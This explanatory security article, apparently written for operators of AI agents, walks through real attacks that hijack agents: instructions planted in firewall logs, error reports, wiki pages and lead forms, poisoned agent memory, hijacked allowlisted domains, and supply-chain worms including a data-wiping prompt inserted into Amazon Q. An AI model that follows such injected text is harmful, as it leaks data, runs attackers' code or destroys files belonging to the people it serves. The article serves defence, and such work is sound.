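SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's claim that the attack "worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code". SC Media adds that Claude Code was running the Sonnet 4.6 model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that the test used Cloudflare's own recommended set-up. These reports all rely on Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, so they don't independently confirm the figure. They also don't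 give the number of attempts. If Tenet made ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

Even the bottom of that range is alarming, but it applies to one model and to text that Tenet wrote for the purpose. Guo and colleagues' fixed injections rarely worked on recent Claude models. Tenet also describes using one AI to refine an attack on another, learning from each refusal which wording the target would accept. An operator with a newer model might well see a rate far below 90%, but should measure it against an attacker who adapts.

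Infosecurity Magazine's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable also needs care, because it seems to be based on the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%), whether or not they have connected an agent. Tenet's search found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500.

Tenet also planted instructions in Datadog and the error tracker Sentry. Both services accept reports from customers' public websites, and the keys for submitting them are often visible in the sites' code. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the IANS article, Brown advises treating these systems as open to anyone. LevelBlue, another security company, ran a similar test using an ordinary web server's log, since anyone can send a request to a public server.

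Vendors can do little about attacker-written text in logs, because investigators need logs that preserve exactly what an attacker sent. Tenet says the platforms acknowledge that they can't fix the problem on their end. An inventory of who can write to each source should therefore list "anyone on the internet, with no account and no review" for a firewall log, even though only a few employees can open it.

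### Summaries and memories that hide their origin

Tenet's Sentry attack went through two agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI for analysing errors, read the planted report and adopted the attacker's "fix" as its own conclusion. A coding agent then requested the analysis, which no longer looked like text from a stranger. It trusted the analysis because it came from Seer, and ran the attacker's code.

An agent with long-term memory can do the same thing to itself. It reads an outsider's text on Monday, saves a note, and on Thursday treats the note as something it knows. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which this can happen:

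- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it.
- The agent has standing instructions to save anything useful, and it judges the text useful.
- The agent condenses a long session into notes, and the text survives the condensing, perhaps because the attacker repeated it.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the text introduced.

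Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In each test, they first gave the agent a task that involved hostile text and checked whether the attacker's instruction had entered its memory. They then started a new session, asked a related question, and checked whether the saved instruction affected the agent's answer or actions.

The instruction entered memory in 34% of cases for OpenClaw and 67% for Hermes. Once there, it influenced the later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes.

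Most of that gap probably comes from the agents' design, since both used the same model. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw looks something up only when it runs a search. The features that help Hermes learn from its work also make it easier to poison.

Some of the planted texts stated a false fact, such as a made-up company login procedure, without giving any command. These attacks relied on the agent deciding that the fact was worth saving. OpenClaw saved such facts in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. The best of the four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable commands or triggers but only 42.5% of those without. A filter can't do much better when the text looks exactly like a normal entry in a company manual.

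The study tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates could be very different for others. For email, chat and web tasks, Dash and colleagues also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which is not how it would arrive in practice. They did not test memories shared by several users. A company might find shared memory attractive, but it would let text picked up in one employee's session affect everyone else's. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates memory poisoning with an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service, so the problem isn't confined to experimental agents.

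The obvious remedy is to store each note's origin with the note. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that a note's content is a poor guide to trust, because a confident-sounding injection earns a high trust score. The paper instead uses the lower of a source score and a content score. A persuasive note from an anonymous commenter then scores no higher than the commenter, and the score stays low even if a trusted agent rewrites the note. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter design that keeps new notes in a separate store until software outside the model promotes them to trusted memory. The software can promote only structured entries with little authority, so the agent has less freedom to write useful notes in its own words.

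The invented company's support agent has this problem even without a memory feature, because it both reads tickets and comments on them. It might find an "official workaround" in a stranger's GitHub issue, repeat it in a ticket comment, and a week later read that comment under the name of the company's own agent. The inventory should therefore list the agent as a writer to the ticket queue, with the same trust rating as the least trusted source it reads, which here is github.com, where anyone with a free account can post.

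### What a wiki editor can borrow from the agent

Few companies could show that every sentence in their wiki came from a trustworthy person. It is more useful to work out what an untrustworthy person would gain by writing there, which depends on how that person's permissions compare with the agent's.

By planting instructions in a page, its author can gain at most the abilities that the agent has while working with the page and the author's own account lacks. If there are none, the author could have done the same damage directly, and the main attraction of using the agent is that someone else's name appears in the log. If there are some, write access to that single page lets the author borrow the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy.

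EchoLeak is an extreme case because the outsider had no permissions inside the company, so *A* − *W* included everything Copilot could read. It also shows that limiting an agent to the permissions of the person asking the question doesn't solve the problem. Copilot could open only what the employee could open, but it was following the outsider's instructions.

The invented company's wiki has a page on fixing a common build error. All 400 employees and 30 contractors can edit the page, and the support agent can read the company's private code.

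| Who wrote the text | What they can do themselves | What they could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer on the product | Read and run the code, propose changes, comment on tickets | Little except the agent's name |
| A salesperson | Comment on tickets | Access to the code, use of the sandbox, the ability to propose changes |
| A contractor who writes help pages | Edit the wiki | All of the above, plus access to tickets |
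| A customer whose email an employee pasted into the page | Send emails | Everything the agent can do |

Suppose the contractor adds an instruction to the page, then opens a support ticket from a private email address, posing as a customer. An engineer later asks the agent about the build error. The agent reads the page, follows the instruction, looks up private code and posts it as a comment on the contractor's ticket. If the ticket system emails comments to customers, the contractor receives code they weren't allowed to see. The agent has used only approved sources, and its network log shows no blocked connection.

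The company could narrow the gap by letting the agent read only wiki pages that product engineers alone can edit, or by denying it the private code in any session that uses the wider wiki. Reddy and Gujral suggest something similar for Copilot, which would answer from one level of trust at a time and include outside material only if the user asks. A finer-grained version would label each document by the least trusted person who has edited it.

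Another approach is to let the agent propose an action but not carry it out. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) argues that code outside the model has to enforce the approval, because a rule in the prompt is only more text for an attacker to argue against. Tenet's agent could then have drafted the DNS change, but a person would have had to accept it. The support agent's pull requests already work this way if an engineer must review them before they change the code. Its ticket comments don't, so the company should require approval for them or remove the agent's permission to post them. To avoid permission overload, the company should require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

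### The reply that staff are vetted

Many security teams will accept this about outsiders but object that the salesperson and the contractor are different, because the company knows who they are and has checked their backgrounds, and the wiki records every edit. An employee who plants an instruction risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution.

This argument does make the good-faith premise far more plausible for a staff wiki than for Reddit. Most people with a job to lose won't attack their employer, and a company can investigate a named employee in ways that it can't investigate an anonymous commenter. But the premise has to hold for everyone who can edit a page, and a small risk per person adds up. Suppose each of the 430 editors has a one in 1,000 chance (a made-up figure) of turning malicious or losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that this happens to at least one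 of them is then about 35%.

Investigation also comes after the harm. Cloudflare's *Cyber Briefing Issue 6* (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike fired an employee who had allegedly passed confidential company and customer information to an outside hacking group. If the allegation is true, the hackers already had the information by the time CrowdStrike identified a suspect. An agent leaves even less time to intervene, because it can act on a planted instruction within seconds of reading it.

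An attack through an agent is also harder to prove against its author than an ordinary theft of files. The access log will show that the agent opened the code on behalf of an innocent engineer. An investigator can trace the attack to the contractor only if the company has kept a record of which pages the agent read and which version of each. Even then, the contractor can say that they pasted the text from a customer's email without noticing the instruction. That might be true, since employees do paste in customers' emails.

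Contractors should have their own row in the inventory. Another firm may have vetted them, possibly to a different standard, and their accounts sometimes stay open after a contract ends. They also tend to have narrow permissions, which is sensible but gives them more to gain from a powerful agent.

The argument fails completely when an account is stolen. The thief hasn't been vetted and doesn't fear dismissal, but the edit history shows the employee's name, so the document still appears to come from a trusted author. According to an article on longform.social, the security firm Mitiga showed that an attacker could capture the access token that Claude Code uses to connect to an outside service. The service's log then shows a real user, a valid session and a network address belonging to Anthropic, even though the user never made the request. Anthropic considered the report out of scope because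 the attacker must first get the user to install a malicious package.

Stronger logins and quick removal of old accounts make theft less likely, but the company can also make a stolen account less useful. Suppose the agent reads only build pages that 25 product engineers can edit. With the same made-up odds, the yearly chance of at least one bad or stolen account falls from 35% to about 2.5%. A thief who took over one of those accounts could already read the code without the agent's help.

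## Checking that approved names have not changed hands

A company adds a name to its allowlist because it trusts the party running it at the time. A different party could later take over the name, much as a thief can take over an employee's account. The company therefore needs to keep checking that the approved party still runs each name on the list (the control premise).

| How the approved party loses control | What the stranger does | Where a check could detect it |
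|---|---|---|
| A domain expires | Registers it | The registration record, and usually DNS |
| A subdomain still points to a deleted cloud resource | Creates a new resource with the old name | The subdomain's DNS alias, before the stranger finds it |
| A user renames or deletes an account | Registers the old account name | The account's creation date or permanent ID |
| An intruder hacks the site | Changes the pages | Only the pages, or a report of the hack |

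### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Companies that use it can turn on Web-to-Lead, a public web form where potential customers leave their details. Whatever a visitor types goes into the customer records. In July 2025, Noma, the security firm that later found GitLost, discovered that an attacker could steal data by combining this form with an approved domain that had expired.

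According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field. Agentforce follows them only when an employee makes a routine request to deal with the new lead, which it also carries out. In Noma's demonstration, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and leaked them through the web address of an image in its answer, as in EchoLeak.

Salesforce's allowlist, which limited the domains that could supply images to the employee's browser, should have stopped this last step. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum user's repost of Noma's report, reproduces the list's 22 entries, most of them related to Salesforce or its subsidiary Slack. Salesforce had let one of its own domains on the list expire, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then sent the data to Noma's server because the domain was still on the list.

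The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported it on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on July 31. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had recovered the domain and put its other fixes in place by September 8. Noma published its findings on September 25.

The expired domain made the outbound claim false, because an approved destination now belonged to someone else. The form made the inbound claim false by letting anyone on the internet write text that the agent would read, so the attacker's instructions would have reached the agent even if Salesforce had renewed the domain. Renewal might not even have stopped the leak, since the list also allowed images from anywhere on Amazon's cloud, where anyone can rent space.

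Salesforce's main fix is a "Trusted URLs" allowlist, which Agentforce has enforced since September 8, 2025. It is meant to stop agents from producing or calling links to unlisted addresses. Salesforce described it as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was not promising to keep hostile text away from the agent.

Salesforce's fix is also an allowlist, which customers must maintain themselves. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must add every external domain their agents need, or the agents may stop working properly. An administrator who adds 40 domains in a hurry could easily forget about them, and one may expire, as Salesforce's own domain did.

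Claw Times, a minor news site that cites CSO Online and VentureBeat, reports a second leak in which Capsule Security again used a public lead form to take over an Agentforce agent. This time the agent emailed the customer data out. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and that agents now need a person's confirmation by default before they act through email.

### Forgotten subdomains

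An organisation can also lose control of part of its website while it still owns the domain. Suppose a university builds a conference site on a cloud service and adds a DNS record that points conference.example.edu to it. After the conference, someone deletes the site but forgets the DNS record. If the cloud service lets customers choose their own site names, a stranger can create a site with the old name, and anyone who visits conference.example.edu will then reach the stranger's site.

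*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by monitoring cloud-hosted sites that belonged to large companies, governments, universities and other popular domains for three years. The number of monitored sites grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million over that time. The study found 20,904 hijacks, and the victims included 31% of the Fortune 500. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days.

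About three-quarters of the hijackers used the sites to push spam pages up search rankings rather than to target AI agents, but anyone who can publish spam on a subdomain can also publish instructions to an agent. Some hijackers had also obtained valid security certificates, so a secure connection doesn't prove that the approved party still runs the site.

A well-known name offers little protection against hijacking. *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) reports that in February 2025 a group called Hazy Hawk took over a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the agency appears to have used to test an app. The same group hijacked subdomains of Berkeley, University College London and Deloitte. On a Honeywell subdomain, it put up a plausible page about thermostats, which could fool an employee who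 checked the site with only a glance.

An agent could have read the hijacked pages if its allowlist covered cdc.gov and all its subdomains, but not if it listed only www.cdc.gov. Operators should therefore list exact hostnames where they can.

### Renamed accounts and hacked sites

Some allowlists approve a single account on a shared site, such as one organisation's pages on GitHub. This is much narrower than approving the whole site, but account names can change hands too. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) examines this problem on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When a user or organisation deletes its account there, anyone can register the name.

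Researchers searched Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues for models whose original authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own models under the old titles. Both catalogues then deployed the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the machines running them.

A transferred model is harder to spot than a deleted one. If the author deletes the account, requests fail and somebody will probably investigate. But if the author moves the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and everything seems to work. The redirect lasts until a stranger registers the old name, and users then receive the stranger's model without interruption. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared.

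Even daily scans can be too slow. In January 2026, the developer of an AI assistant called Clawdbot renamed it Moltbot and briefly released the old GitHub and X account names. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) reports that attackers who were watching took both within seconds. Only the account's owner can prevent this, by keeping the old name.

A hacked site gives an operator even fewer signs to check. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) points out that attackers who break into a legitimate website abuse its hosting but not necessarily its DNS. The registration, DNS records and certificate may all stay the same, in which case alerts for those changes won't go off and the operator has to rely on someone noticing the hostile pages. A hijacked maintainer account causes a similar problem on a package registry.

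Monitoring page content is also difficult. Frieß and colleagues found that they couldn't identify hijacks from content changes alone, because legitimate sites change all the time. They had to look for similar changes across many sites and inspect them by hand. A company with a short allowlist could still watch a few rarely edited pages, but a news site would trigger constant false alarms.

### An earlier warning from training data

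*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that approved names can become unreliable over time, in the data used to train AI models. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. The paper examined what would happen if an attacker bought the expired domains on such a list.

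For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million. An attack can succeed with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it, which misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

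The main remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six datasets now do this, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the original files. Sites had often resized or re-encoded the others.

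A hash ties approval to the content instead of the name, and so does saving a copy. The invented company's support agent reads the Python documentation, which the company could download, check, and store internally, then take docs.python.org off the list. If someone later hijacked the site, the agent would be unaffected until an employee fetched a new copy. This wouldn't work for GitHub issues, which are useful because they are current.

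### How quickly a list decays

Suppose a list has 70 entries, about as many as the Codex preset, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of changing hands without the company noticing. Both numbers and the independence of the entries are assumptions. The chance that at least one entry changes hands in a year is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰, or about 30%. If nobody checks the list for three years, the chance rises to about 65%.

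Two studies give some support to the 0.5% figure. In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that the three oldest datasets, from 2010, 2014 and 2015, had 6.5%, 4.5% and 3.7% of their images on expired domains, or about 0.5% per year in each case. Frieß and colleagues' count of hijacked cloud sites comes to roughly 0.3% per year. Neither study measured allowlists. The rate for allowlists could be lower, because an expired domain may never get a new owner and an approved supplier probably looks after its domain better than the average image host. It could also be higher, because neither figure includes ordinary hacks.

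An operator can improve the result by removing entries or by checking them more often. The table assumes that every check catches every change.

| Entries | At least one changes hands during a year | A stranger holds at least one just before a monthly check | The same, just before a weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

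Removing entries from the allowlist makes it less likely that one will change hands. Checking more often only shortens the time a stranger holds an entry before anyone notices. That time would average six months with yearly checks, about 15 days with monthly checks, and three or four days with weekly checks.

Real checks will do worse than this. Some of the hijacks that Frieß and colleagues found lasted 15 days or less, so a monthly check could miss them entirely. The entries also aren't independent, since one supplier may own several and let them expire together. For the same average rate, that makes it less likely that at least one entry changes hands in a given year, but more likely that several do at once.

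Attackers also look for abandoned domains that other people still trust, and an old allowlist may contain several. This is a good reason to start with entries that nobody uses. They do nothing for the company, and nobody is likely to notice if the domains expire, but a hijacked agent could still send data to them.

### A maintenance routine

Most of the work is ordinary record-keeping, and an operator can automate much of it:

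1. **Give each entry an owner and a review date.** The owner should be someone whose team needs the source. The record should say why the company approved it, which party ran it at the time and when its registration expires. If the review date passes without a renewal, the proxy should drop the entry. When an owner leaves the company, someone else has to adopt the entry or let it go.
2. **Set alerts for registration and DNS changes.** Useful triggers include an approaching expiry date, a new registrar, new name servers, and an alias that points to a different cloud service or to nothing. An alert for every new IP address would produce too much noise, because large sites change theirs constantly. For an approved account on a shared site, record its permanent ID if it has one, since a stranger who takes the name will get a different ID.
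3. **Remove unused entries.** The proxy's log shows which names the agent has contacted. An entry with no legitimate use in 90 days, say, can go, since it takes only a minute to restore. Replace entries that cover all of a domain's subdomains with the few hostnames that appear in the log.
4. **Agree in advance when to suspend a hacked site.** One person on call should be able to suspend an entry after a credible report, without waiting for proof. Restoring it should take more, such as a statement from the site's operator that the intruder is out, and a fresh look at the pages the agent uses.

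Alerts can miss a change of owner because many registration records hide the owner's name, and a company can be sold without any change to its domain. Software can't easily determine whether the approved party still exists and still runs the site, so the yearly review should check this.

Suspending a site doesn't undo the effects of the agent's earlier visits. After a hack, the operator should find out when it began and use the agent's logs to list what the agent read from the site after that date. The operator should also delete any notes the agent has saved to memory since then.

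## Checking packages, repositories and agent extensions

A package registry can deliver hostile files even if its management hasn't changed for years. GitHub owns npm, for example, but anyone with an npm account can publish there, so it's no safer to assume that the registry's owner wrote a package than that a forum's owner wrote a post.

Approving a single repository is narrower, but the approver sees only the files that are there that day. The maintainers can change them the next day, and building the project often requires fetching dozens of other people's packages from a registry.

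### One installation, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks the company's support agent why a chart has stopped displaying. The agent tries to reproduce the fault in its sandbox. It installs a charting package from npm, reads the documentation and clones the project's repository from GitHub, connecting only to approved hostnames.

| What arrives | Who can write it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
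| The charting package | Its maintainers, and anyone who steals their credentials or breaks into their release system | Run when the agent tests the chart |
| The other packages it needs (its dependencies) | The maintainers of each one, whom nobody at the company chose | Run when the charting package calls them |
| Installation scripts | The maintainers of any package in the installation | Run commands immediately, before anyone has looked at the files |
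| README files and other documentation | The maintainers, and outsiders whose edits they accept | Put text in front of the model |
| Instruction and settings files in the repository | Anyone who can change the repository, and any program already running in the sandbox | Tell the agent how to behave, or run commands when it starts |

OpenAI names a dependency's README as one possible source of prompt injection. Such an attack works only if the model follows the README's instructions. The computer runs installation scripts directly, so even a model that resists every injection offers no protection against a malicious script. The script can also leave instructions in the workspace for the agent to read later.

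A set-up script may have more network access than the agent. Codex's cloud set-up scripts, for example, have full internet access, so a hostile package they install can contact any server even if the agent has no access. An operator who reports that "the agent is offline" should also report what the set-up stage could reach and which files it left behind.

Developers can't inspect every package their AI agents install by hand. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the security vendor Bloom Security at dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350, or about 16 every working day, on some developers' machines. These figures exclude dependencies.

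### Hostile releases of trusted software

In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that code editors download as an extension from a public marketplace. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, and presented this as cleaning up the system.

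Customers who had approved only Amazon's own Q extension still received an attacker's prompt from Amazon. The attacker inserted the prompt on July 13, according to Particle News' *Amazon bolsters Q extension security after malicious prompt injection*. Researchers alerted Amazon on July 23, and Amazon released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon also replaced the token and withdrew the bad version. It found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, but Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* mentions researchers who said the code ran without causing damage.

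A month later, an attacker tried to use victims' AI tools against them. Nx, a set of build tools for JavaScript projects, is installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that one of Nx's automated workflows could run text from a pull request's title as a command, so an outsider could run code by opening a pull request. The attacker used this flaw to steal Nx's npm publishing token, then uploaded malicious versions of Nx on August 26. Their installation scripts searched each machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and posted the results in a public GitHub repository.

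Nx says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five. In that time they leaked more than 2,000 secrets, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

Nx recognised the fakes because they lacked signed provenance, a cryptographic record of the source code and build system that produced a package. But npm doesn't require provenance, so users' machines had installed the fakes anyway. Nx then switched to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a project's build system without a long-lived token. Nx also now requires a person to approve each release.

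In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 automatically stole publishing credentials. According to Unit 42, this family of worms uses a developer's stolen npm token to log in as that developer, adds itself to their other packages and publishes them. Other developers install those packages, and the process repeats without any help from the attacker. The November version ran before installation finished. An earlier wave in September started with phishing, according to AlgeriaTech's *What Shai-Hulud 2.0 Did and Why It Matters*.

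BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* reports that the November attack began on the 21st and nobody detected it until the 24th. It used more than 350 maintainers' accounts, and counts of infected packages range from 492 to 1,000. Datadog Security Labs estimates that it took data from at least 500 GitHub users in 150 organisations. The last infected package Datadog saw appeared on the evening of November 24, perhaps because npm had started blocking new ones. Victims still had to replace any credentials the worm might have read.

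### From one package to GitHub's own code

Trusted publishing removed the long-lived tokens that attackers had been stealing, but in May 2026 an attacker got around it. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes the attack on its popular JavaScript libraries. An outsider opened a pull request, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran its code. The code planted files in a cache that the official release process also used. When a maintainer later merged someone else's harmless change, the release process loaded the planted files, and code in them took the process's short-lived permission to publish.

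InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attacker used TanStack's real publishing permission, so the malicious versions carried valid provenance. An outside researcher raised the alarm 20 to 30 minutes later, but npm generally doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove the files, which delayed the removal by hours.

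According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, a contributor to Nx installed one of the bad versions almost an hour after the researcher's report, while working on an unrelated project. Fifty seconds later, the attacker was making changes on GitHub with the contributor's credentials. On May 18, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension, under the contributor's name.

The malicious Nx Console extension stayed on Microsoft's marketplace for about 17 minutes and on the Open VSX marketplace for 36 minutes. It had passed Microsoft's automated checks, including a malware scan, and was withdrawn only because a maintainer noticed a routine email about a release that nobody had planned. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations, possibly because Microsoft's figure leaves out automatic updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced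 to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reports that attackers stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories as a result.

TanStack cleared its caches and rebuilt the faulty workflow. Nx now requires a second person to approve each release of the extension, as it already did for its main product. Before that change, a company that approved Nx because of its main product's release process would have been wrong to assume the extension had the same safeguard.

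The largest of the later attacks, ChainDrop, came on August 4, 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the projects' own release systems to publish 11 infected packages with valid provenance. One of them, keyv, had more than 150 million weekly downloads. The worm then spread with stolen credentials and infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages within four hours. Other firms' counts range from 353 packages to at least 868 (The Hacker News, *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages*, 2026).

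npm restored the earlier version of keyv after about 100 minutes, but two other infected packages were still the default downloads that evening. The worm also left a program on victims' machines that ran more of the attacker's code if someone revoked the stolen GitHub token. In a related October attack on a package called Tensorlake, that program deleted the user's files, as Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports. An operator whose agent has installed such a package should isolate the machine and remove the program before revoking tokens, although the usual advice is to revoke them first.

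By then, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described these worms as ordinary. A risk assessment is out of date if it treats a hostile release of a popular package as unlikely.

### Package names that models invent

An agent can also install a hostile package without anyone breaking into a trusted project. Language models sometimes recommend packages that have plausible names but don't exist. If a model repeatedly produces the same name, an attacker can discover it, register it and wait for an agent to request it. The agent then gets the attacker's package from the approved registry.

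Checking that a package exists doesn't help, because the attacker has already published it. A waiting period helps only if the attacker registered the name recently. The safest rule is to let the agent install packages that the company already uses and require a person to approve any new name.

The rate of invented names varies with the model and the programming language, so operators should measure it for their own agent. One way is to run several hundred typical tasks with installation turned off, record each package the agent requests, and look up the names. Someone should also examine obscure packages by hand, since an attacker may already have registered an invented name. If none of 500 requests is for an invented name, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). At 350 installations a month, that would be about two invented names a month.

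### Instruction files, skills and tool servers

Coding agents automatically load files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describe how a project works. These files are useful because the agent treats them as guidance, but anyone who can change the repository can change that guidance. Other settings files can run commands directly.

ChainDrop's attacker added settings files of this kind to keyv's repository. Opening the folder in the editor VS Code ran one copy of the malware, and starting Claude Code there ran another, even if the developer hadn't installed the package. In October, dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) reported that attackers had placed a worm in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners, and that it could start through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code.

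Code editors often ask whether the user trusts a folder before running anything from it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that let a malicious project run commands automatically, but only after the user had trusted the folder. People may accept the prompt because they want to read the code, without realising that they have also agreed to run it. For an agent that works unattended, the operator has to decide in advance which folders to trust, and should not trust outside repositories.

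Skills and tool servers raise the same issue more directly. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server, such as GitHub's MCP server, gives the agent tools and a description of each one, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions and steal data without the agent noticing anything unusual.

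Reading a server's tool descriptions before approving it is worthwhile, but a remote server can send different descriptions the next day from the same hostname, and a skill that updates itself can also change after approval. The operator can save a hash of each description and skill file at approval and have ordinary code refuse any that no longer match until someone has reviewed the change. The hashes don't cover the results a tool returns, and a remote server's owner can change what a tool does without changing its description. Running a fixed version of the server inside the company prevents the owner from doing this.

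The agent's list of tool servers needs protection too. Antipov (2026) reports in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* that an npm worm infected coding assistants through a fake tool server. If programs in the sandbox can edit the agent's settings, a hostile package may be able to add an unapproved server. The settings should therefore be read-only from inside the sandbox.

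### What each control proves

Operators have four common ways to control which packages reach an agent. Each of them gives evidence for a different claim.

| Control | What it proves | Where it would have helped | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and hash pinning | The files are the same as when someone recorded them | Projects that kept their existing versions during any of the npm attacks | A hostile version that someone records during an update |
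| Signed provenance | Which source code and build system produced the package | Nx in August 2025, if installers had refused unsigned versions | TanStack and the first ChainDrop packages |
| Waiting period | Other people have had time to find a fault | Nx, TanStack and ChainDrop | A fault that nobody finds in time |
| Internal mirror | Someone at the company chose this version | Invented names and releases that nobody has chosen | A hostile version that someone chose without reading it |

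Pinning works best with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including dependencies. A version label alone can be weaker. On GitHub, maintainers label versions of their code with tags, and ChainDrop's attacker replaced keyv's tag for version 6.0.0 with one that pointed to different code. After the May attacks, both TanStack and Nx started pinning outside build tools by hash. Pinning also keeps old faults in place, so somebody still has to update the packages and decide whether to trust each new version.

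Provenance is still worth requiring, because it forces an attacker to get into the real release process or otherwise obtain a valid record. But it can't show that the maintainer wanted the release. Cross reports that the Tensorlake worm could generate valid provenance for the copies it published. Adebayo also describes a flaw in trusted publishing. npm identified a project's repository by its name, not its permanent ID, so a stranger who obtained an abandoned name might have been able to publish the package. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, and GitHub shipped a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

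The recent attacks are the strongest evidence for waiting periods. The TanStack package that the Nx contributor installed was 77 minutes old, so even a two-hour wait would have blocked it. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the same attack reached two employees' devices, which had not yet received a waiting-period setting that would have prevented the download. The attacker took some credentials from internal code repositories, and OpenAI had to replace the certificates that identify its apps as genuine. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company suffered a ransom incident through the same packages.

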